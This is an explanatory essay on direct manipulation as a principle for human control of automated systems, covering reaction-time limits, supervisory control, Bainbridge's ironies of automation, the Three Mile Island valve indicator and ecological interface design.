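# Direct manipulation as a principle for human control of automated systems, and its limits when systems act fast

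## What direct manipulation is

Direct manipulation is a style of computer interface in which people see the things they are working on, act on them by physical means such as pointing and dragging, see the result at once and can undo it. An everyday example is dragging a file icon onto a folder icon. The idea became established in office software, but engineers also applied it to power plants, aircraft and remote machinery. In these systems, the design of the interface affects how much control operators keep over a machine that does part of the work by itself, sometimes faster than they can follow.

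Ben Shneiderman, the computer scientist who named direct manipulation, used driving a car as a favourite example in *Direct Manipulation* (1983). The driver sees the road through the windshield and turns the wheel left to go left. The car responds immediately, and the changing view shows whether the turn needs to be tighter or wider. The driver therefore makes a long series of small corrections, each in response to the result of the last. If the driver had to type LEFT 30 DEGREES, and then a second command to find out where the car was, they would have to commit to the whole turn in advance and couldn't see it while it was under way.

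### The 1983 definition

Shneiderman's definition has four parts. First, the object of interest, such as a document, a drawing or an industrial plant, is continuously represented on the screen, so the user does not have to ask to see it. Second, the user makes physical movements with a mouse, joystick or touch screen, or presses labelled buttons, instead of using commands with a complicated syntax. Third, operations must be rapid, incremental and reversible, and their effect on the object must be visible immediately. Fourth, a beginner should be able to do useful work with a handful of commands and learn the rest gradually. The fourth part concerns training, while the first three concern control and depend on one another. For example, an undo command is of little use to someone who cannot see that something has gone wrong.

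Shneiderman's first example was the display editor, a forerunner of today's word processors. Older line editors showed one line at a time and took typed commands, such as UP 6 to move up six lines. To see the effect of a change, the user had to type another command. A display editor showed 24 to 66 lines at once, laid out as they would look on paper. Arrow keys moved a visible cursor, and when the user deleted a word, the remaining text closed up immediately. Users could therefore see mistakes while they still remembered making them, and reverse them with a backspace or an UNDO command. Shneiderman argued that easy reversal makes people less anxious about making mistakes or destroying a file. He also cited a 1980 dissertation by Teresa Roberts in which work with display editors took half as long as work with line editors.

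VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet, also made the consequences of an action visible. A user could set column 4 to hold the sum of columns 1 to 3, and any change in those columns then changed the fourth. In a larger model, changing a cost updated profits while the user watched. Users could safely try out a number, because typing the old one restored the old result. But the screen showed only 20 rows and up to nine columns of a sheet that could have 254 rows and 63 columns, so in a big model most of the changes happened out of sight.

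Shneiderman explained the drop in errors by dividing users' knowledge into two kinds. Syntactic knowledge covers the arbitrary details of a command language, which people learn by rote and soon forget. For example, one text editor of the time used K to keep a file, while another used it to kill the file. Semantic knowledge covers what an operation does, such as moving a sentence from one paragraph to another. It lasts and carries over from one program to the next. Direct manipulation lets people work almost entirely from semantic knowledge.

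Margono and Shneiderman's *A Study of File Manipulation by Novices Using Commands vs. Direct Manipulation* (1987) gives this some support. Thirty people who had never used an Apple Macintosh or an IBM PC created, copied, renamed and erased files on both, using icons and a mouse on the Macintosh and typed commands on the PC. They averaged 0.80 errors on the Macintosh and 2.03 on the PC. They were also faster on the Macintosh, taking 4.80 minutes against 5.77, but this difference was smaller and statistically weaker. Almost everyone struggled with the mouse for the first few minutes, and five people never got comfortable with it. The tasks were very simple, and the two computers differed in much more than the style of interface.

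Other comparisons had more mixed results. Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez (1992), in *Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits*, cite an early study in which newcomers did worse with icons than with menus or commands. In a later study, direct manipulation was faster for several file-management tasks, but typed commands did better on one type of task. The benefit seems to depend a good deal on the task and the design.

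Shneiderman acknowledged that direct manipulation has problems. In a series of studies, people who received a detailed flowchart of a program understood, debugged and modified it no better than people who had only the code. Whether a picture helps depends mainly on what it contains, and a cluttered one can add to the confusion. Users also have to learn what icons mean, which can take as long as learning a word, or longer. Icons also take up space, and an experienced user would rather see a list of 50 document names than ten icons with shortened labels. A picture can also mislead users, who may grasp the analogy quickly but draw wrong conclusions about which operations it permits. This last problem is probably the worst in the control of machinery, since an operator who has misread the picture will act with confidence.

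### Distance and engagement

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) explains why some interfaces feel direct, which a list of features does not. It argues that an interface feels more direct when the interface itself demands less thought, and it divides this mental effort into two parts. The gulf of execution is the effort of turning an intention into an action the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the effort of working out from the display what state the system is in and whether the action achieved its goal.

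Crossing either gulf involves two kinds of distance. Semantic distance is the gap between how a person thinks about a task and what the interface can express. Hutchins and colleagues give the example of an operator who wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising but has only a meter that shows the current level. A single reading doesn't show the rate, so the operator has to read the meter, wait, read it again, and divide the change by the time that has passed. A display of the rate itself would remove both the wait and the arithmetic.

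Articulatory distance is the gap between what an expression means and its physical form. The distance is small when a user moves a mouse left to move a cursor left, because the movement resembles the result. For output, a moving graph and a table of numbers can carry the same information, but people see a trend much more easily in the graph.

Directness requires engagement as well as low distance. Engagement is the sense of acting on the objects themselves instead of through an intermediary. Hutchins and colleagues contrast interfaces built as conversations with interfaces built as model worlds. In a conversation, the user describes the desired action to the computer, and the computer describes the result, while the objects stay hidden. In a model world, the user acts on a representation and watches it change. For example, on most systems of the time, a list of file names was only text, and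 doing something to a name on the screen did nothing to the file. In a model world, the item on the list behaves as if it were the file, and the user can pick it up and use it in the next action. To maintain this illusion, the system must also respond without delay, except where a delay is part of the task.

Directness comes in degrees. Johnson and Roberts, in *Direct manipulation* (1989), rank four ways of moving a circle across a screen: pulling it with a finger, moving it with a mouse, pressing arrow keys, and typing a command. Each adds a layer of indirection to the one before. They also separate drawing programs, where the image on the screen is the thing the user wants to change, from databases and command-and-control systems, where the screen only represents something else. The second group always has at least one layer of indirection. For example, an operator using a picture of a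 valve on a control-room display can monitor and control the real valve only as well as the sensors and wiring allow.

Practice can make an interface feel direct even when its design is not. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert user of the text editor vi, who thinks of deleting a word, finds that the fingers have already typed "dw", and asks what could be more direct. The gulf is still as wide, but the user has learned to cross it without noticing. Relying on practice is reasonable for something people do a hundred times a day, but it offers little protection in an emergency that comes once a year, because nobody has had the practice.

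They concede a good deal about the limits of the style:

- Repetitive work usually goes better with a script, a written set of instructions that the computer carries out.
- Pointing works well for one object and badly for a class of objects. Deleting every file whose name ends in "text" is a single thought, but as Ballas and colleagues observe, the Macintosh had no single action for it.
- Precision depends on the user's hand, where the computer could sometimes do better.
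- An interface built around the way people already think about a task may keep them from finding better ways.
- A person who does not understand the task gets no help from a transparent interface, because the difficulty of the task comes straight through.

The first two limits push users toward delegation. For example, someone who writes a script to rename a thousand files is telling a machine what to do with all of them instead of acting on each one.

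### When the object acts on its own

Work on direct manipulation covered automation from the start. One of Shneiderman's examples was a Honeywell process control system for oil refineries, paper mills and power utilities. It showed the plant as a coloured diagram on up to eight screens, with red lines marking sensor readings outside their normal range. Pressing a numbered button brought up a closer view of the troubled component, and a second press showed individual sensors, or valves and circuits that the operator could reset. The design was meant to spare operators from having to recall complicated commands in a rare emergency.

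Another example was the industrial robot that a worker teaches by holding its "hand" and guiding it through a spray-painting or welding job while a computer records each movement. The robot then repeats the job automatically. The worker's control is about as direct as it can be during the teaching, but nobody guides the robot during the repetition.

When a machine does a task while a person sets goals, watches and steps in, engineers call the arrangement supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in the US National Research Council workshop report *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, give a strict and a broad definition. In the strict sense, the computer has its own sensors and means of acting, and it responds to new information with only general authorization from the supervisor. In the broad sense, the computer need only condense data into a display or work out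 the detailed actions that a command requires. Their simplest case is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to stop the doors from closing. In larger systems, the supervisor cycles through planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the outcome.

Supervisory control was developed partly to deal with signal delays. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* (1987) that by 1965 laboratory experiments had shown how hard it is to steer a remote arm or vehicle when signals arrive late, and that the Surveyor lunar craft then showed this on a real mission. Supervisory control could avoid the delay by letting a machine on the spot handle the fine movements. It also helped when there was no delay, because a remote arm that was about to collide with something or drop what it was holding had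 to react faster than its distant operator could.

Supervisory control conflicts with direct manipulation in one respect. Hutchins and colleagues wanted to remove the intermediary, whereas Sheridan and Hennessy treat an intelligent intermediary as the defining feature of supervisory control. They trace the name to the boss who gives general orders to a staff and gets summaries back. Johnson and Roberts, writing about office software, saw a similar split. In their view, direct manipulation encourages people to think of a computer as a tool, while interfaces that use ordinary language encourage them to think of it as an assistant or agent. Researchers argued over this choice again in a 1997 debate about software agents.

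Direct manipulation and supervisory control can still work together. *Remote direct manipulation* (Keil-Slawik, Plaisant and Shneiderman, 1991) describes a strong resemblance between them, and Sheridan and Hennessy suggest giving supervisors both detailed and summary displays of the task. A supervisor who can see what the machine is doing and change what it does next keeps much of the direct manipulation Shneiderman described.

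Direct manipulation assumes that an object stays the same until the user acts on it, and this assumption holds less well in automated systems. Ballas and colleagues note that in an office system, changes to the objects mostly come from the user. In a cockpit, other aircraft move whether or not the pilot does anything, and the automation acts as well. A change on the screen may then have nothing to do with the pilot's last action, which makes it harder to judge what that action achieved. Sheridan and Hennessy assume that a supervisor cannot be aware of all events at once, so the system should show only what a particular decision requires and call attention to failures. Someone therefore has to choose in advance what the supervisor will see. Actions are also harder to undo than in a text editor, because the process continues while the operator thinks. A tank keeps filling, and closing the valve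 does not recover water that has already spilled.

A remotely controlled microscope shows how easily the properties of direct manipulation can be lost. Keil-Slawik and colleagues redesigned a workstation that pathologists used to examine tissue on a microscope at another site. A satellite link carried the picture and a modem carried the commands. A slide could take several seconds to start moving. The pathologist might see that it was about to overshoot, but the command to stop also took a few seconds to work. The slide overshoots by its speed multiplied by the total of the picture delay, the pathologist's reaction time and the command delay. If these add up to three seconds, a slide moving at one millimetre per second stops three millimetres too far. Someone at the other site could also bump the slide, which would make the position on the screen wrong.

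Their remedy was to have the pathologist specify a destination instead of a motion, and to show the starting state, the command issued and the progress so far. The pathologist no longer had to judge when to stop the movement. This change moved the design slightly from direct manipulation toward supervisory control, and it gave the pathologist better control of the slide than the more direct method did.

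In the 1983 definition, "rapid" describes the computer. Once the object moves by itself, the person has to be quick as well, and there are limits to how quick a person can be. Four questions then bear on whether anyone was really in control of an automated system:

- What could the person see, and did the display show the quantity that mattered?
- What could the person act on: the process itself, its settings, or only a stop button?
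- How much time was there between the first visible sign of trouble and the point at which it was too late to prevent the harm?
- Could anyone undo the action, whether the person or the machine had taken it?

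## How long a person needs to notice, decide and act

A person can prevent harm only if their response time is shorter than the time budget. The time budget runs from the first visible sign of a problem to the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. The response time is how long the person needs to notice the sign, understand it, decide what to do and act, plus the time the action takes to have an effect.

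Suppose an operator notices a warning after 5 seconds, spends 60 seconds working out what it means and 20 seconds choosing a remedy, and needs 5 seconds to enter the command. The valve then takes 30 seconds to close. The total response time is 120 seconds, so the operator succeeds if the tank would overflow after 180 seconds and fails if it would overflow after 90. A display that made the cause obvious could save most of the 60 seconds spent interpreting the warning, while entering the command faster would save less than 5.

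### From reacting to understanding

Simple reaction time is the time a person takes to make one known response to one known signal. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand, who pressed a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Their reaction time averaged 0.231 seconds, or 0.213 seconds without the delays in the monitor and mouse. Detecting the bull's-eye took about 0.131 seconds of this. People missed about 3% of the bull's-eyes, even though the test lasted only four minutes and a new one appeared every second or two.

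Having to choose between responses more than doubles the time a person takes to respond. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, showed coloured letters to 1,466 adults, who pressed one button for a blue P and the other for an orange P or an F of either colour. The average time was 0.550 seconds, of which 0.319 seconds went on telling the letters apart and choosing a button. People pressed the wrong button about 6.5% of the time. They took about 0.05 seconds longer over letters that shared the colour or shape of the blue P than over letters that shared neither. People aged 18 to 24 averaged 0.472 seconds, and those aged 59 to 65 averaged 0.590.

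More options slow people further. The psychologist W. E. Hick found in 1952 that choice reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, a result now known as Hick's law. Each doubling therefore adds roughly the same amount of time. If a doubling adds 0.15 seconds, for example, going from 2 buttons to 16 adds 0.45 seconds. But *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites research in which the number of choices did not affect reaction time in well-trained people. Someone can probably respond quickly to an emergency even at a large control panel, provided they have drilled for that emergency.

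These times are close to the best people can manage, because participants in the experiments knew what would appear, roughly when, and how to respond. When an event is unexpected, a person has to notice it and work out what it is before choosing a response. Drivers taking back control of an automated car, for example, often need several seconds.

The slowest part of responding can be recovering situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators who ran industrial plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. This was a working habit, and operators could presumably catch up faster in an emergency. Even so, 15 minutes is nearly 4,000 times the average simple reaction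 time, so faster reflexes would do little to help a person who still has to work out what is going on.

### How quickly the interface has to respond

The computer's own delay adds to the response time, and designers commonly work with three limits popularised by the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen. A response within about 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, and Nielsen explains on UX Tigers that users then feel that they, rather than the computer, caused the outcome. This is close to what Hutchins and colleagues called engagement. Up to about 1 second, users notice the delay but keep their train of thought, although they lose the feeling of working directly on the data. After about 10 seconds, their attention moves to other things, so they need some indication of when the computer will finish.

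The limits are less firmly established than their popularity suggests. A sceptical literature review on Web Performance Calendar traces them to Nielsen's 1993 account and then to a 1968 paper by Robert Miller. Part of the original reasoning was an analogy with conversation, in which a silence of more than about four seconds becomes embarrassing. Web Performance Calendar also discusses a 2017 experiment by Forch, Franke, Rauh and Krems, in which the shortest delay that people could notice when using a mouse ranged from 0.034 to 0.137 seconds and averaged 0.065. So 0.1 seconds is roughly right, but some people notice much shorter delays.

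Delays that many people would not notice can still affect control. Queijo and Riley (1975), in *Fixed-Base Simulator Study of the Effect of Time Delays in Visual Cues*, added delays to the picture in a NASA flight simulator while pilots tracked a target. An extra 0.047 seconds could make their tracking worse, and about 0.141 seconds was the most they could tolerate.

In a 1984 review, Shneiderman reported that frequent users mostly prefer response times under a second and get more done as these times fall, but that errors increase when responses come too quickly or too slowly. Users also adopt the system's pace, so a very fast system may hurry them into acting before they have checked the last result.

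### When the process outruns the hand

Speed can undermine human control in four ways. The process can move faster than a person's hand, harm can build up while the person responds, work can arrive faster than anyone can handle it, or a person who has been idle may have to catch up on the situation before acting. The worked examples that follow are illustrative.

Balancing a stick on a palm is a familiar case of a process that can outrun the hand. The further the stick leans, the faster it falls, and the person always reacts to where it was a moment ago. In a simplified model, x is the deviation from the desired state, and x′ is the rate at which it changes:

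x′(t) = p·x(t) − K·x(t − τ)

The first term makes the deviation grow at a rate p if nobody acts. The second is the person's correction, which is proportional to the deviation τ seconds earlier. K is how strongly the person corrects. If K is smaller than p, the deviation keeps growing. If K is too large, the person keeps correcting after the deviation has gone, overshoots, and produces swings that get bigger each time.

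To find the largest K that works, consider a swing that neither grows nor dies away. If its frequency is ω, substituting it into the equation gives p = K·cos(ωτ) and ω = K·sin(ωτ). Dividing the second by the first gives

tan(ωτ) / (ωτ) = 1 / (pτ)

For angles between zero and a right angle, the left side is always greater than 1, so a solution exists only if pτ is less than 1. If pτ is 1 or more, any K strong enough to stop the growth also causes growing swings.

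A deviation that grows at rate p doubles every 0.69/p seconds, so a person with delay τ can hold it only if it takes longer than 0.69τ to double. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, use 0.3 seconds as a typical human delay. With that delay, this kind of feedback cannot hold a deviation that doubles in less than about 0.21 seconds. The task becomes difficult well before that limit. When the deviation doubles every 0.69 seconds (p = 1), any feedback gain K between 1 and about 4.6 works. When it doubles every 0.23 seconds (p = 3), K must be between 3 and 3.5, which leaves the person very little room for error.

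The limit also depends on the person and the task. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* cites estimates of 0.08 to 0.22 seconds for the human delay in balancing, which would lower the limit to between 0.06 and 0.15 seconds.

Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, tested people on a system of almost exactly this form. Volunteers moved one hand from side to side to keep an unstable cursor on a screen for six seconds, and the researchers raised the cursor's growth rate step by step. As the growth rate approached the limit, success fell gradually along an S-shaped curve rather than all at once, and people differed in the growth rate at which they failed half the time. The lag between cursor and hand also shortened as the task got harder,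 so people can evidently speed up when they have to.

A more sophisticated strategy, such as allowing for how fast the stick is moving, can control some deviations that simple proportional correction cannot. But Leong and Doyle show that in this kind of model, whatever the strategy, the delay magnifies small errors in what the person sees, in the worst case by a factor of at least e^(pτ). This factor is about 2.7 when pτ is 1, and about 20 when pτ is 3.

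The factor also depends on where the person looks. For a light stick 1.5 metres long and a delay of 0.3 seconds, Leong and Doyle's formula gives about 2.6 if the person watches a point at least a metre above the hand. It gives about 16 if the point is half a metre up, because that point can appear still while the stick is moving. An operator has much the same problem when the display shows the wrong quantity.

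Designers therefore need a margin. *Active and passive stabilization of body pitch in insect flight* gives a rule of thumb from control theory: reactions should be several times faster than the growth of the instability. If "several" means three, a person with a 0.3-second delay should have to handle only deviations that take at least 0.62 seconds to double.

People can also lose control of slow processes, because τ includes the time an action takes to have an effect. If a correction takes ten minutes to work, a person using this kind of feedback cannot control a deviation that doubles in less than about seven minutes, however quickly they react. The limit applies only to processes in which deviations grow on their own. If a process merely drifts, p is zero and a gentle enough correction will always work.

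### When harm or work piles up

A system can also do harm at a steady rate while someone is responding. Suppose a faulty program makes five irreversible payments a second, and a person takes 40 seconds to notice, work out what is happening and stop it. By then the program has made 200 payments. A person who responded in 20 seconds would still be too late for 100. If the program made one payment every ten seconds, a 40-second response would be too late for only four. If the first payment is also the first visible sign of trouble, no one can respond in time to stop it.

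A person can have enough time for each decision and still fall behind because there are too many of them. Suppose five items a minute need a person's decision and each takes 20 seconds. The person can finish three a minute, so the backlog grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 items are waiting, and a new one will wait 40 minutes before anyone looks at it. If the time budget for each item is ten minutes, the person is now too late for every new one. To keep up, they would have to make a decision every 12 seconds without a break. People in this position are tempted to approve things without reading them, which is a familiar problem with AI agents that ask for permission.

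### When the person has been idle

Bainbridge explains why a person who watches a machine is often badly placed to take over from it. Designers may automate a plant because they regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, but they still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, often with little support. The operator mostly has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

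Taking over a task from a machine while it is under way requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. A formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time watching may perform like an inexperienced one. If a reading then looks odd, they have trouble telling whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged their own correction. A takeover also demands more skill than normal operation, because something has usually gone wrong by then. The drop in performance just after a takeover is called the automation deficit.

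Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned the process by running it manually, and that later generations would lack that experience.

Even a skilled operator needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. People who control a process by hand build up predictions and decisions about it over time and keep them in mind. Someone who has only been watching may have to act with very little information. Suppose a vessel will overheat in ten minutes and the remedy takes two. An operator who has been controlling it all shift has eight minutes to spare, but one who needs 15 minutes to catch up will be seven minutes too late.

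Operators can't avoid this problem just by watching more carefully. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, as evidence that even highly motivated people can't pay effective visual attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and somebody still has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write numbers down without taking them in.

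A computer can decide faster than an operator and take more factors into account, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" for the human monitor, since designers may have installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the job.

Automation can also shorten the time an operator has to respond by masking a fault. For example, a controller may open an inlet valve a little further each time a leak grows, which keeps the water level normal until the valve is fully open. If this masks the leak for 55 minutes of an hour-long failure, the operator has five minutes left. Bainbridge proposed that the automation should monitor for unusual changes of this kind and fail in an obvious way.

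Automation seems to help most when people are busy. Bainbridge cites experiments by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single process better by hand, but performed better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study by Ephrath, computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

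Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their normal work, so the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, and written procedures cannot cover every possibility. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers use training, procedures, design and automation to limit the variability of human performance, but that few of these measures would work without that variability.

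### Alternatives to acting in the moment

When people cannot respond within the time budget, they can still keep some control over the outcome in five main ways. For example, they can make decisions in advance, or designers can give them more time.

A person can command at a higher level by setting a goal or rule, as the pathologists with the remote microscope did when they chose a destination for the slide. This also helps with a backlog. If a rule can settle three of the five items that arrive each minute, the person needs only 40 seconds for the other two and can keep up. But people then no longer see every decision. Bainbridge argues that if they need to check the details, the computer must work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

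An enforced delay is a compulsory wait between a decision and its effect. If the faulty program had to hold each payment for 60 seconds, a person who responded within 40 seconds could cancel all 200. The wait has to be longer than the person's response time, including the time to notice the problem. A delay helps little when the action is urgent or when nobody checks the waiting actions.

A late response matters less when people can reverse the system's actions, but reversing them also takes time. Reversing 200 payments at 20 seconds each would take more than an hour, and the recipients might already have spent the money. An undo command is most useful when it can reverse a whole series of actions at once and nothing else depends on them yet.

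A preset limit is a bound that people set in advance on what a system may do, and that a machine enforces. With a limit of 20 payments, the faulty program would stop after four seconds, before anyone had noticed a problem. The limit would also block the 21st payment on a day when all the payments were legitimate, so someone has to decide how much inconvenience the protection is worth. Bainbridge generally preferred automatically checking the effects of an operator's actions to checking each step, because there may be several good ways to reach the same result.

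Bainbridge recommended an automatic stop, which halts or pauses a system without waiting for a person, wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. A person can stop the system instead if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. When there is less time, a highly practised manual response may "buy time", and a machine can carry out any steps the operator has no time for. Some systems cannot stop safely. An aircraft in flight, for example, has to be kept stable, so its automation must keep working or hand over to someone who can fly it. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge considered a reliable automatic response necessary whatever it cost, and thought engineers should not build the system if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

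## Experiments with displays for automated plants and cockpits

Bainbridge wanted automated systems to fail obviously. On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel made it appear closed. The operators could have stopped the leak with a second valve, and they had more than an hour and a half to do so before the water fell below the top of the reactor core.

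### The valve light at Three Mile Island

The accident began shortly after 4 a.m., when the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let off the pressure. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but radioactive material in the core kept giving off heat, so the core still needed water around it. The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the cooling system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity.

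The panel light showed whether the valve was receiving the electric power that opened it. When the power went off, so did the light, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. Such a light can be accurate for years because a valve nearly always responds to its signal, but it misleads people when the valve jams, which is when they most need to know its position. IChemE's *Three Mile Island incident summary* lists the lack of a position indicator among the root causes and describes a "command to close" signal as an inadequate proxy for one.

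Control Global's *What Caused the Three Mile Island Accident?* recommends a switch on the valve and an alarm for any conflict between the valve's position and the signal it has received. The alarm is useful because an open valve is normal when pressure is high and a signal to close is normal once pressure has dropped, so neither reading alone reveals the fault. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to show the position of these relief and safety valves in the control room, as the NRC's *Task II.D* records.

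Operators at the Beznau plant in Switzerland had faced a similar failure with a better display. According to a reader's comment on Jack Devanney's Substack, which cites the Rogovin Report on Three Mile Island, Beznau's control room had a mechanical indicator of the valve's position, and the operators found the fault in about three minutes. The comparison is informal and the two plants differed in other ways, but finding the fault at Three Mile Island took far longer, more than two hours.

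The crew at Three Mile Island also relied on an accurate reading of the wrong quantity, the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor that helps control its pressure. The level was rising, so they concluded that the system had plenty of water and cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it. But steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the pressurizer while the total amount of water fell. The rising level and a simultaneous drop in pressure were together signs of a leak, but the operators had to work this out themselves while more than 100 alarms went off within minutes.

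The operators dismissed other clues for understandable reasons. Under one procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the pipe below the relief valve indicated that the valve was open. The pipe reached 285°F, but the operators were used to readings close to 200°F because of a small leak. They also expected the pipe to stay hot for a while after the valve had opened and closed.

Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, investigated the first 150 minutes of the Three Mile Island accident for the NRC. They built a full-scale model of the control room from 280 photographs, and the crew on duty that morning walked through their actions in it. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. Operators had made 800 changes to the labels. The written procedures gave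 very little help in diagnosing the stuck valve, and trainees spent only 5% of their time on simulators. Malone and colleagues attributed the crew's errors to the equipment, information, procedures and training rather than to deficiencies in the operators. An indicator of the valve's true position would have removed the most misleading signal, but operators would still have had to find that indicator in a badly organised room.

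Closing the second valve easily stopped the loss of water, but by then the core had overheated and nobody could reverse the damage.

### Drawing the heat cycle

Control rooms of this period typically had one indicator for each sensor. Jones, Shaheen and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Direct Perception Displays for Nuclear Power Plants*, explain that operators had to combine the readings in their heads to work out the state of the plant. This is hardest when the plant is behaving abnormally or changing quickly. An integrated display combines several readings into one picture that shows how they relate.

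Beltracchi (1987), in *A Direct Manipulation Interface for Water-Based Rankine Cycle Heat Engines*, proposed a display that draws the process of turning heat into power. In a Rankine cycle, a pump pushes water into a boiler or steam generator, where it becomes steam. The steam drives a turbine, then condenses back into water and returns to the pump. The display used live measurements to plot the water's temperature against its entropy at different points in the cycle. Entropy rises when the water takes in heat and falls when it gives heat up. The display joined the points into a closed figure and showed it beside live diagrams of the equipment.

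The figure is useful because its area has a physical meaning. In an ideal cycle, the heat that enters or leaves at a constant temperature is

heat = temperature × change in entropy

with temperature in kelvin, measured from absolute zero. Take a simplified cycle in which each kilogram of water takes in heat at 500 kelvin and gives it up at 300 kelvin, with an entropy change of 5 kilojoules per kelvin each time. It takes in 2,500 kilojoules and gives up 1,500, which leaves 1,000 to do work. On the display this is a rectangle 200 kelvin high and 5 units wide. If a fault in the condenser raised the lower temperature to 350 kelvin, the bottom edge would move up and the available work would fall to 750 kilojoules. An operator could see the figure shrink without doing any arithmetic.

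A diagram of this kind can also show the curve at which water starts to boil. Operators could then watch a point move toward the curve as the cooling water approached boiling. At Three Mile Island, the water began to boil five and a half minutes into the accident, and the crew did not realise it.

Jones and colleagues describe experiments by Neville Moray and others with a version of Beltracchi's display that combined the information from 35 meters. Nuclear plant operators were almost 30% better at diagnosing disturbances with it than with a simulation of the separate meters, even though the new display was unfamiliar. This result is encouraging for diagnosis, but it doesn't show how much sooner the operators would have corrected the disturbances.

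A display can also combine too much information. Jones and colleagues cite a 1968 warning that operators may lose touch with the underlying values as more of them are combined. For example, a display that shows only the difference between inflow and outflow reads zero whether both are 50 litres a second or 5, although the lower flow might mean that a pump has nearly failed. Anokhin (2017) reports that participants in an early test of a heat-cycle display for a boiling water reactor thought it would suit training novices, but found it so crowded that they could not easily understand the situation.

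Jones and colleagues wanted operators to control the plant through the display as well as read it, so that moving a valve's icon would move the valve. They applied this idea to starting up a reactor, which takes many hours and involves hundreds of variables and several hundred pages of written procedures. An operator who skips a step in the paper manuals gets no warning. The proposed interface would show how far the operator had got and block steps taken in the wrong order. Jones and colleagues acknowledged that extending this to faults raised difficult problems. Engineers know the right order for a start-up in advance, but in an unfamiliar fault the interface might block an unexpected action that would fix the problem.

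### Ecological interface design

In *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1988) turned these ideas into a general method called ecological interface design. It starts from three ways people control their actions. Skilled control is nearly automatic, as when a driver stays in a lane. Rule-based control means recognising a familiar sign and applying a known response. Knowledge-based control means reasoning about how the system works, which is slow and prone to error but may be the only option in a new situation. An interface should support all three without forcing people to reason harder than the task requires.

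The crew at Three Mile Island relied largely on rules. Their training taught them not to let the cooling system fill completely, so they reduced the flow of water when the pressurizer level rose. This rule works when the system is intact. They would have had to compare the amounts of water entering and leaving to see that it no longer applied. An ecological display is meant to show that relationship so that people can notice when a familiar rule has stopped working.

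Researchers call this direct perception, a term from the psychologist James Gibson. Flach (1988), in *Direct Manipulation, Direct Engagement, and Direct Perception*, distinguishes it from Shneiderman's direct manipulation and from the direct engagement of Hutchins and colleagues. The distinction matters in a control room because an operator might perceive the plant's state directly but act on it through typed commands, or drag a valve icon without knowing what the plant is doing.

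Much of the early testing used a simulator called DURESS, in which two pumps feed two heated reservoirs through a network of valves. The operator must supply enough water from each reservoir and keep each at the right temperature. The system is small, but its variables interact, because adding cold water to meet demand also lowers the reservoir's temperature.

A water balance shows what an ecological display adds. The rate at which the volume in a reservoir changes should be

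change in volume = inflow − outflow

If 10 litres a second flow into a tank and 8 flow out, the volume should rise by 2 litres a second. If it is falling by 1 litre a second, either 3 litres a second are leaking or a sensor is wrong. A conventional piping diagram may give all three numbers, but the operator has to notice that they are inconsistent. An ecological display can show the flows and the level so that the mismatch is visible.

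*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a six-month study on DURESS II, a later version of the simulator. It compared an ecological interface with one based on a piping diagram. Participants started the system up, adjusted it, shut it down and handled routine and non-routine faults. The study's length matters because a new display may help only until people have learned the old one, which a short experiment could miss. The non-routine faults matter too, because people can memorise the remedy for a fault they meet many times. But DURESS II is far simpler than a power plant and has none of the danger.

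Many laboratory studies had found benefits from ecological displays, but Lau, Jamieson and colleagues considered the evidence insufficient for nuclear plants, partly because earlier studies of power generation had tested university students (*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, 2008). They therefore recruited six licensed crews from a boiling water reactor and tested them in a full simulation of the same type of plant. The new displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern one operator in each crew.

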